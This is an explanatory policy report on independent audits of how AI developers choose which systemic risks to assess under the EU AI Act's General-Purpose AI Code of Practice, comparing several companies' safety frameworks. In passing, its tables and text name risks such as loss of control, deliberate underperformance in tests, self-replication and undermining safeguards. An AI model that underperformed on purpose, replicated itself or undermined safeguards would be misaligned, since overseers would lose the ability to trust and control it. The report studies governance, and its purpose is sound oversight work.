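# Independent audits of how AI developers identify and select systemic risks

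## What the audit would check and why it has been proposed

Before releasing a powerful new general-purpose AI model, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google examine it for large-scale dangers, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. No company can examine every conceivable danger, so each draws up a list and chooses much of what goes on it. In an independent audit of risk identification, an outside party would examine how the company made its list and whether it left out anything that belongs there.

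Independent audits have been proposed because the company that would pay to assess a risk also decides whether the risk counts as systemic. As of December 2026, no developer or auditor appears to have published an audit devoted to this decision. Parts of such an audit exist in law, company practice and other industries, but the rest has only been proposed.

### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from European law. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into a variety of products. The model behind ChatGPT qualifies because it drafts letters, corrects computer code and runs inside other companies' software, while a program that only reads X-rays does not. The Act calls the company that develops such a model and places it on the market a "provider", though most writers say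 "developer".

A risk, in the Act, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A systemic risk has to meet further conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
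- It can spread at scale along the chain of companies and products that use the model.

A model that let a few amateurs disable hospital networks across several countries would pose a systemic risk. The term doesn't cover errors such as a chatbot misquoting one shop's refund policy, because much weaker models make the same mistake and the damage stays small.

Risk identification means compiling the risks a model could pose and determining which are systemic. A team might start with thirty candidates, from nerve agents to election fraud to teenagers' attachment to chatbots. Risk selection is the part of that work in which the team decides which candidates go forward to full assessment. Suppose the team drops attachment to chatbots because older, weaker models encourage it too, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Another team using the same definition of systemic risk could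 reply that the newest models are much more engaging and reach far more people.

European rules limit this discretion in one respect. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks whatever their own analysis concludes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They follow a set process to decide for themselves which other risks to assess.

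### Three jobs that share one name

People use "audit" for at least three kinds of work, and much of the confusion about what auditors can promise comes from mixing them up.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give it a series of hacking exercises and count how many it completes.

A check of adherence compares what the company did with what it had promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider could do this. The reviewer breaks the developer's safety framework, the published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks, into specific controls. The reviewer then uses records and interviews with staff to check whether each control is in place.

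Adequacy means that the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough for the risks involved. Homewood and colleagues leave the assessment of adequacy to a separate kind of review. Signatories of the Code must assess both the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them, normally every 12 months, but they make both assessments themselves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The auditor then gives assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. Test results can be evidence in such an audit, but they cannot establish whether the company tested for the right things.

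A hypothetical case shows why the difference matters. A developer's framework lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks. Outside testers test the new model for all three and find it below the company's danger thresholds. A reviewer then confirms that the tests ran on schedule, the right executives signed off and the company published what it had said it would. Both reports are accurate. But the developer has also licensed the model to a dozen companion apps with millions of users, and nobody has studied whether it deepens emotional dependence or encourages self-harm, because the framework does not include either risk.

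The gap is plausible. Public mental health is among the examples that the Code's signatories must draw on when they compile their lists, yet Brundage and colleagues found that leading developers' policies only partly cover "emergent social phenomena", a category that includes emotional dependence and the facilitation of self-harm. A reader of those two accurate reports would make what they call an "abstraction error", a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from a sound finding about one part of it. Their examples concern parts of a company, such as a well-behaved flagship model that distracts from a riskier internal one, but the same reasoning applies to a list of risks. A good result on every listed item doesn't support any conclusion about the items left off.

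An audit of risk selection would therefore partly check adherence (whether the company followed its own procedure for making the list), but it would mostly judge adequacy.

### The argument for an outside check

The argument rests on three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported reason for the audit is that every later step depends on the list of identified risks. Under the Code, developers write scenarios, run model evaluations, estimate probability and severity, and set a standard of acceptability for each systemic risk they have identified. A risk they did not identify gets none of this. Even open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and monitoring after release are part of the analysis of risks already on the list. A dropped risk can return to the list, since developers must consider serious incidents and near misses when they compile it, but by then the harm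 or near miss has already happened.

A short list is therefore cheaper. Each extra entry means more experts, more testing and possibly a delay, because a signatory must not go ahead with a model unless it finds the risks acceptable. Dropping an entry may take only a paragraph in an internal memo. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest in developers racing for capability, speed and market position while also judging when their own systems are too dangerous to release. They add that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. These incentives do not prove that any company has dropped a risk to save money, and companies also have reasons to look thorough, such as lawsuits and nervous customers. Brundage and colleagues also point to groupthink, the habit of close-knit teams of keeping their doubts to themselves, which could shorten a list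 without anyone intending it.

The remaining premise is that outsiders can hardly see an omission, because a risk that nobody assessed may leave no trace, whereas a failed test leaves a score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Nine developers monitored between two and four areas of risk, and most did not explain why they had left others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for documenting their reasons for exclusion.

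Those scores are based on published documents, and a company might keep careful minutes that it never publishes. Stelling and colleagues note that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a developer with strong practices and little documentation from one that promises a lot and does little. Other public ratings have the same limitation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies and includes risk identification among its 37 indicators, but it relies on published material and what companies choose to disclose in a survey. Homewood and colleagues note that directors, senior managers and employees on other projects may also be unable to see whether their company is following its framework.

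### What developers and regulators already know

Developers know their models better than an auditor who arrives for a few weeks, because they trained them and see how customers use them. That is a good reason to leave the decision about which systemic risks to select with the developer, but a weaker reason for nobody else to review it. Judging systemic risk also requires knowledge of subjects outside the model, such as how an epidemic spreads or how an election goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems when they tested models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. This is only indirect evidence for auditing risk selection, because the institutes found faults in the models rather than risks missing from the developers' lists.

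The other half of the objection is that regulators already see the paperwork an auditor would be paid to read. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Signatories of the Code also send the Office a report on each model, normally by the time it goes on the market, redacted only where national security laws require it.

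One reason for an audit is that the developer's report must describe its process for identifying risks and justify the systemic risks it found, but the Code does not expressly require it to list the candidates it rejected, with reasons. Officials can ask for records of key decisions, but the developer need not gather them in one place until asked, so someone at the Office must first suspect a gap. Martino Lena makes a similar but broader complaint that developers take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these positions as decisions.

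Staffing is the other difficulty. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two AI Office units handling compliance and the risks of the most advanced models together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

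Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly to avoid concentrating oversight in one institution and partly because governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, though that shortage is also an argument for hiring more officials. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out outside assessments of AI, which gives them a stake in who does the auditing.

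A company could instead rely on internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) presents internal assurance as a way to give boards, regulators and the public confidence that a company is adequately identifying its systemic risks. Internal auditors would have easier access than any outsider, and the Code provides for external assurance only "as appropriate". But they are employees, and seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read earned no credit for involving internal audit.

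Homewood and colleagues name fees, staff time, false reassurance and leaks as drawbacks of outside review, and they cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. An audit of a developer's list of systemic risks would probably be less exposed to such incidents than most audits, because the auditor would need memos, meeting records and interviews far more often than the model itself. Some of those memos would still be sensitive, such as a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a bomb.

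### From auditing models to auditing the list

Expert support for outside audits of AI predates the Code, but it was for a narrower kind of audit, of models before their release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, who rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that these third-party audits would reduce it. Almost two-thirds put them among the ten measures they thought would work best together.

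In that question, an audit meant outsiders with technical access examining a model to help judge whether it was safe. A separate item, on outside assessment of how companies test for dangerous capabilities, drew 63% to 83% agreement. Neither item covered whether the company had picked the right dangers to test for. In written comments that came closer to this issue, several respondents warned that the value of a risk assessment before release depends heavily on who conducts it and how independent they are, and some doubted that audits alone could deal with complex or long-term risks.

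The percentages should be discounted somewhat, because only a quarter of the 303 people in the target group completed the survey. Industry made up 17.2% of that group but 7.9% of the respondents. Uuk and colleagues also asked everyone to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator oversaw them. That assumption is generous for audits, because the profession that would do them barely existed.

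Proposals have since shifted their focus from the model towards the company. Homewood and colleagues concentrated on whether developers keep their promises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation and set their own criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". This comes close to auditing the choice of risks, though they don't single it out. By September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) had described a growing number of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates calling for independent assessments in the United States. On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading developers had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. That headline, like the question in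 the 2024 survey, is about models.

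## How a developer decides which systemic risks to assess

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act leaves it unclear what this involves in practice. Signatories to the European Commission's Code follow the procedure it sets out, while other developers may use their own. Under Measure 2.1, the developer lists candidate risks, analyses each one, decides which are systemic and adds the four that the Code specifies. Under Measure 2.2, it writes scenarios for each of these systemic risks.

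A signatory has to finish this work before it puts a model on the market. It repeats the steps if it has reason to think the model's risks may no longer be acceptable and, for its most capable models, generally every six months. It doesn't have to redo any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so a decision to drop a risk can carry over to the next round.

### Compiling the candidate list

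The developer starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any serious harm fits one of these. The appendix adds about a dozen examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

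Developers must also consider information from several sources. Some of it is general research, such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts or vulnerable groups. Some concerns the model itself and similar models, including reports of serious incidents and near misses. The rest comes from the AI Office, from international initiatives it has endorsed and from the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

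Data on how people use a model can also reveal risks that nobody predicted. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July the AI Office showed signatories how such data could contribute to their risk assessments. For example, if usage records showed thousands of people asking a model how much of a medicine to take, a developer might add dangerous medical advice to the risks it assesses.

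The result is a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. Risks qualify easily, but the developer still has plenty of freedom in compiling the list. It can work through the examples in the appendix one by one or use them only to prompt discussion, because "draw upon" fits either reading. It also decides how finely to divide the list. It could make "false content" a single entry, or list election rumours, forged evidence and bad medical advice separately. A team can dismiss one broad entry in a sentence more easily than three precise ones.

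It is also unclear how much effort a developer must put into looking for risks. The Code describes research methods in Measure 3.1, but that measure covers risks the developer has already identified and scales the effort to each one. The Code sets no minimum effort for finding risks that nobody has yet identified.

### Analysing each candidate

Next the developer examines the nature and sources of each risk. Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's conditions on advanced capabilities, market impact and spread. Six contributing characteristics also inform the decision:

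- The risk grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only in the most capable models.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Suppose that banks, funds and private savers all take financial advice from the same model, and it tells them all to sell at once. The danger grows with the number of users, develops within minutes, needs only one triggering event and could set off a chain reaction. The damage may be reversible for markets but not for some savers. It is also unclear whether the risk grows with capability, because a better model might give sounder advice, but more people would follow it without checking. The Code assigns no weights to these characteristics, so two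 careful teams could disagree about the same risk.

Appendix 1.3 lists the sources of risk: 14 capabilities (what a model can do), 10 propensities (what it tends to do) and 13 affordances and other factors (mostly about the setting in which people use it). In the financial example, a developer might note the model's forecasting ability, its tendency to invent facts and its number of business users. The lists are not exhaustive, and the Code does not prescribe a format for the analysis.

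### "Specific to high-impact capabilities"

The condition that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities gives a developer its strongest ground for excluding a widespread harm. If a much weaker model can cause the same harm, the developer can argue that the harm does not meet this condition, however many people it affects. A model's wide reach can help to establish a significant impact on the EU market, but it does not show that the harm is specific to the most advanced capabilities.

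Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, examine the limits of that argument. If "specific" meant that only the most advanced models could cause a harm, biological weapons would not qualify, because weaker models can already make them somewhat easier to build. Yet the Code treats them as a systemic risk. They therefore conclude that a risk qualifies if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models. They would prefer a looser reading, under which an ordinary ability such as writing text would count because the most advanced models have it too. They concede that this is hard to defend, since the Code and the AI Office's guidelines appear to mean more specialised abilities.

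Their reading leads to different conclusions about discrimination and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. They find the evidence on discrimination mixed, because larger models may show less explicit bias but some studies found more implicit bias. They still count large-scale discrimination as systemic, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. A developer could object that wide use and trust are not capabilities.

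Hallucinations meet the same test less well. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the argument depends on the direction of the change. A problem that shrinks as models improve is hardly specific to the best ones, even if it does more total damage because more people rely on the answers.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* supports a broader view of systemic risk. It includes "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among systemic risks, and it connects systemic risk with a model's reach, reliability and fairness as well as its capabilities. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties of their own. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter leaned toward a narrower view. The tools they recommended to the Commission included a statement that the obligations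 apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

The capabilities of the most advanced models keep rising. Hacker and colleagues say the AI Office's guidelines reject any fixed level of high-impact capability. They worry that a model could therefore fall outside the rules when stronger ones appear, although its users and dangers stay the same, and they propose a more stable reference point. A listed risk could be dropped in a similar way. Once cheap models can do something that only the best could do a year earlier, a developer could argue that the risk is no longer specific to advanced capabilities, even though more people now have the means to cause it.

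A developer might want to leave a risk out of its assessment because its model already refuses dangerous requests. Hacker and colleagues argue that the developer must judge the risk as if the model had no such safeguards. Otherwise, it could use its existing safeguards to avoid the duty to have them. Measure 2.1 does not state this explicitly, but the Code's glossary supports their reading because, in risk assessment, "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.

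### Making the decision and adding the mandatory risks

The Code devotes one line to the decision itself, which requires the developer to identify systemic risks based on its analysis. When in doubt, the developer must interpret the appendix in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition. It does not have to consult outsiders at this point or find a minimum number of risks. A company that followed every step and found no systemic risks beyond the four mandatory ones would appear to have complied.

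Appendix 1.4 describes those four as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons significantly easier to acquire or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
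- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A signatory cannot drop any of these risks, but it can choose how to handle them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare. It adds that evaluations have mostly dealt with standard releases and have covered other settings, such as trusted access programmes for selected users, less consistently.

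A developer can also narrow a risk through the scenarios it writes. Developers must write "appropriate" scenarios, but they judge how many to write and how detailed to make them. The scenarios affect the tests because evaluators must match the skills of the attackers described in them when drawing out what the model can do. A developer whose only cyber scenario is a criminal gang holding a hospital to ransom will prepare different tests from one that also considers an attack on a power grid, though both could truthfully report that they had assessed cyber offence.

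### The consequences of leaving a risk out

Most of the later duties in the Code attach to individual risks on the final list, so a dropped risk escapes them. For each listed risk, the developer must, among other things:

- run state-of-the-art model evaluations, for which the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases;
- bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless it cannot find any or the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed;
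- set measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, or in some cases use other criteria;
- decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards for the risk in question. This duty, too, applies to each risk separately. Researchers can still use the public product to study a risk the developer has dropped, but the Code gives them no right to access the less restricted version for that purpose.

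The developer also has to judge the model's overall systemic risk, which could in principle lead it to reconsider a candidate risk it dropped. But by then it will have test results for the listed risks and probably little more than a short written analysis of the others.

Developers must set measurable tiers for the four mandatory risks, but they may use other criteria for any additional risk that does not suit tiers. The difficulty of placing a risk such as discrimination on a numerical scale, a common excuse for exclusion, is therefore no reason to leave it off the list.

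Some protection remains even against risks the developer has dropped. Signatories must report serious incidents whether or not they had listed the risk. They have 10 days after learning that their model was involved in a death, and 15 days if it was involved in serious harm to physical or mental health. Other parts of EU law cover some of these harms too. Hacker and colleagues expect the Commission to deal with discrimination at first mainly through the AI Act's rules on particular high-risk uses, such as hiring, but they point out that many ordinary chatbots fall outside those rules.

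### How four risks became mandatory

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) was more explicit than the final version about developers choosing which systemic risks to assess. It committed signatories to "selecting and further characterising" systemic risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". The final version, published that July, commits them to "identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model".

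"Selecting" risks implies that the choice is the company's to make, whereas "identifying" them implies that the risks exist independently and that the company could miss one. The newer term, "identifying", lets an auditor check a developer's finding against a definition. The change may make little difference in practice, because the definition leaves so much open to interpretation.

The four mandatory risks did not change between the third draft and the final version. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the third draft, describes the same four as the "selected types" in Appendix 1.1, followed by "other types" in Appendix 1.2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, asked the drafters to at least move the risks it considered unproven to the "other types" list, where larger developers could keep studying them. This suggests that the second list was optional.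 In the final version, the four are in Appendix 1.4 as "specified" risks, and Appendix 1.1 contains the examples that signatories must draw upon.

Hugging Face thought that only cyber offence was concrete enough to measure. It called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major role in problems such as misinformation on platforms. It argued that, without a scientific consensus on how to test for such risks, large companies could produce results that looked relevant, while small, open developers could not prove they had been diligent. In comments on the first draft, Hugging Face had also warned that better-evidenced risks would probably get too few resources.

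Hugging Face has an interest in light duties for open models, and its view of the evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced several times. But its objection that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant is still relevant, because the final text does not specify when persuasion becomes harmful.

Other critics wanted a longer mandatory list. Hacker and colleagues note that fundamental rights are one of the five broad types of risk but not one of the four mandatory risks, which mention them only under harmful manipulation. They doubt that developers will reliably consider discrimination or hallucinations when only the developer's own analysis can select them for assessment. They recommend adding large-scale discrimination and systematic misinformation to the mandatory list, or at least stating when developers should presume that a risk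 to fundamental rights is systemic.

The research literature also covers many more than four risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists 13 categories, including discrimination, economic disruption and the erosion of democracy. The list is a useful guide to which risks a developer might consider, but it doesn't determine which ones to select, because a harm can be serious and well documented without being specific to the most advanced models.

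Another objection is to the definition of systemic risk on which the procedure rests. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI* summarises a paper in which the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis criticises the Act's unclear and overlapping terms, such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". He worries that developers could exploit them, for example by admitting that a risk is significant while denying that it is systemic. This is a prediction, not a finding about any company's conduct. But the final Code repeats the Act's definition almost word for word as the essential characteristics of systemic risk, so the loophole he describes remains.

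There were still good reasons to keep the mandatory list short. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension in the working groups that helped draft the Code. They say the large American technology companies and campaigners concerned with existential risk wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention for harms already affecting vulnerable people. The broader approach would have brought developers more uncertainty and costs that might be impossible to calculate. Hacker and colleagues sympathise with the second group but accept that the first had a valid legal argument, because the Act requires a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities and much simpler systems have produced biased results since the 2010s.

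The connection with advanced capabilities is easier to show for weapons and cyberattacks, and Appendix 1.4 also cites international approaches as a basis for its choices. A short list gives regulators the same minimum set of risks to examine at every company. That minimum is reasonable if developers take the rest of the procedure seriously, but the Code gives them the least direction on the rest.

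### Guidance in 2026

Official guidance has so far focused more on who manages systemic risks than on how developers choose which ones to assess. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the Code's rules on responsibility within a company and includes a detailed checklist. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published similar guidance for Measure 2.1 or revised Appendix 1. The chairs suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

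The AI Office can meanwhile ask companies for explanations. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Martino Lena wants to go beyond case-by-case questions and proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind developers' safety claims. This would make those choices visible without telling companies how to make them.

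## Which risks developers have chosen so far

The leading developers have chosen similar risks. Nearly all of them cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of losing control over a model. They disagree most clearly about manipulation. Google DeepMind and Microsoft set danger thresholds for it, OpenAI is still working out how to assess it, and Meta leaves it off its main list. None of these four companies' frameworks has a separate category for discrimination, emotional dependence or most of the other social harms that the Code mentions.

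### The lists in late 2026

OpenAI uses two lists of risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on severe risks, has three "Tracked Categories" that staff measure at every major release: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers the Code's four mandatory risks. This second document is meant to satisfy a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks, and it also serves as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires.

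The newer document hasn't replaced the older one, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, follows the same three Tracked Categories.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies on periodic risk reports. In the first, in February 2026, Anthropic concentrated on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Meta announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* the same month. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has not committed to assessing all four mandatory risks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from June.

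Cohere is a Canadian signatory of the Code that sells mainly to businesses. METR, an evaluation group, compared safety policies in *Common Elements* (2025) and found that, as of March 2025, Cohere emphasised risks in particular domains instead of looking only at catastrophes. Cohere may have revised its framework since.

| Developer | Main risks assessed | Watched less closely or handled elsewhere | Stated reason for the choice |
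|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; deliberate underperformance in tests; self-replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological weapons | The main risks meet five criteria |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Harmful manipulation, for which the approach is "exploratory" | A "holistic" assessment of severe harm, informed by legal requirements |
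| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research (as of version 3.0) | Catastrophic risks that it considers less salient | Focus on the most salient catastrophic risks |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models | Lower levels of some of the same capabilities | The most critical threats need the most rigorous governance |
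| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Other domains, through separate work | Potential for severe, large-scale outcomes |
| Microsoft | Weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation | A broader set of risks, under its general AI policies | Highest priority by severity and likelihood (2025 version) |
| xAI | Risk domains that follow the Code's safety chapter | Other risks, where relevant to a particular model | Significance and severity thresholds |
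| Cohere, as described by METR | Risks in particular domains as well as catastrophic ones | No separate group described | A focus wider than catastrophe |

Two companies can list the same risk and do very different amounts of work on it. OpenAI's newer framework lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company builds safeguards mainly against the biological and chemical ones. It says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

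The "watched less closely" column also covers different arrangements. OpenAI's five "Research Categories" are types of capability that it does not yet consider ready for full tracking, but the company can move one to full tracking when it understands it better. Google DeepMind has lower thresholds, called "Tracked Capability Levels", for some risks already on its main list. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant, before it reaches the critical level.

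### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an unusually explicit test for choosing risks. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*.

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from a model's capability to a severe harm. The pathway is short when a model teaches a novice to grow a known pathogen. It is much longer when AI gradually weakens a democracy, because the harm passes through newspapers, parties and courts, and experts can disagree about every step. A danger that nobody has thought of yet cannot meet this criterion, because nobody can identify its pathway.

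A risk is measurable only if tests for it closely track the potential for harm. This requirement favours abilities that a model can show in a laboratory, such as breaking into a computer, over harms that depend on who uses the model and for how long. Emotional dependence, for example, may develop over months of conversation, and a test of the model alone would reveal little about it.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It argues that a high threshold gives the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and it addresses lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work. But deaths, injuries, and economic damage are poor measures of many violations of fundamental rights. If biased software unfairly rejected a million job applicants, the injustice would be enormous, yet it might not meet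 either threshold.

A risk is "net new" under OpenAI's criterion if the same kind of actor could not have caused the outcome at the same scale and cost with the tools available in about 2021 and without frontier AI. Old problems such as propaganda and discrimination tend not to meet this criterion, although one could argue that AI changes their scale or cost. The fixed date gives the criterion an advantage over the Code's condition that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities, because a harm that was impossible in 2021 still counts as new even after cheap models can cause it.

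The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately, or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. This tends to exclude slow harms that society might still correct, such as job losses. A slow harm can meet the criterion if it is irreversible, so which harms are included depends heavily on who decides whether a remedy is feasible.

A risk that fails any one of the five criteria can be kept off the main list. If a chatbot with a billion users gave bad medical advice that gravely injured one in every 500,000 of them, 2,000 people would be injured. That arguably counts as "thousands", and the causal pathway is easy to describe. But people could already find bad medical advice in 2021, the injuries would accumulate gradually, and the company could correct the model. OpenAI could reasonably leave this risk out under its own rules.

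The answer might be different under the Code, because speed and irreversibility are only contributing characteristics and a risk can qualify even if it is hard to measure. A developer that applied OpenAI's criteria to the Code's candidate list would therefore drop some risks for reasons that are not decisive under the Code.

OpenAI softens the effect with its Research Categories. For each one, the company promises to develop threat models (accounts of how the harm could occur), improve tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. This is better than ignoring risks that are hard to measure, but staff do not have to measure the Research Categories at every release.

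The choice of main categories also affects which safeguards apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, expresses moderate worry about the danger thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, because only that category triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). If so, a weak cybersecurity threshold could delay protection against misalignment.

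OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework describes a looser, "holistic" process that draws on internal research and, where appropriate, advice from academics, specialists, industry bodies and governments. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but the harm to the 2,000 patients in the example would not count as a "single incident" because it happened to them one at a time. The definition is open-ended, so OpenAI could still include such a risk.

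OpenAI then says that this analysis led to the four risks in the document. It does not name any risks it considered and rejected, and its account of risk identification does not repeat the five criteria. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company examined, say, large-scale discrimination and found a good reason to exclude it, or considered only the Code's mandatory risks.

More changes are likely. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It had just slowed some of its training after a security incident involving Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The post describes stronger monitoring, alignment and security, but does not include a new list of risks or new criteria.

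### Changes to the lists

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying that many of the challenges needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level" and that the risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion. It didn't explain which criterion persuasion failed. The first reason concerns who can best reduce the risk, which is not one of the five criteria and does not make the risk smaller. OpenAI said it would continue to ban political manipulation in its products, investigate influence operations and study how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

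OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories in the same revision, citing classified information and physical barriers such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. The physical barriers bear on how likely the risk is. Secrecy makes the risk difficult for a private company to study, which is a good reason to ask a government for help with testing, and OpenAI said it would consult American national security officials.

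OpenAI also split up an older category called model autonomy. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category because OpenAI considered it a distinct, new and potentially irremediable danger that the company could measure separately. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became Research Categories because their threat models were not "sufficiently mature". Under these criteria, OpenAI can therefore track a danger with no precedent, provided it thinks it understands the danger well enough.

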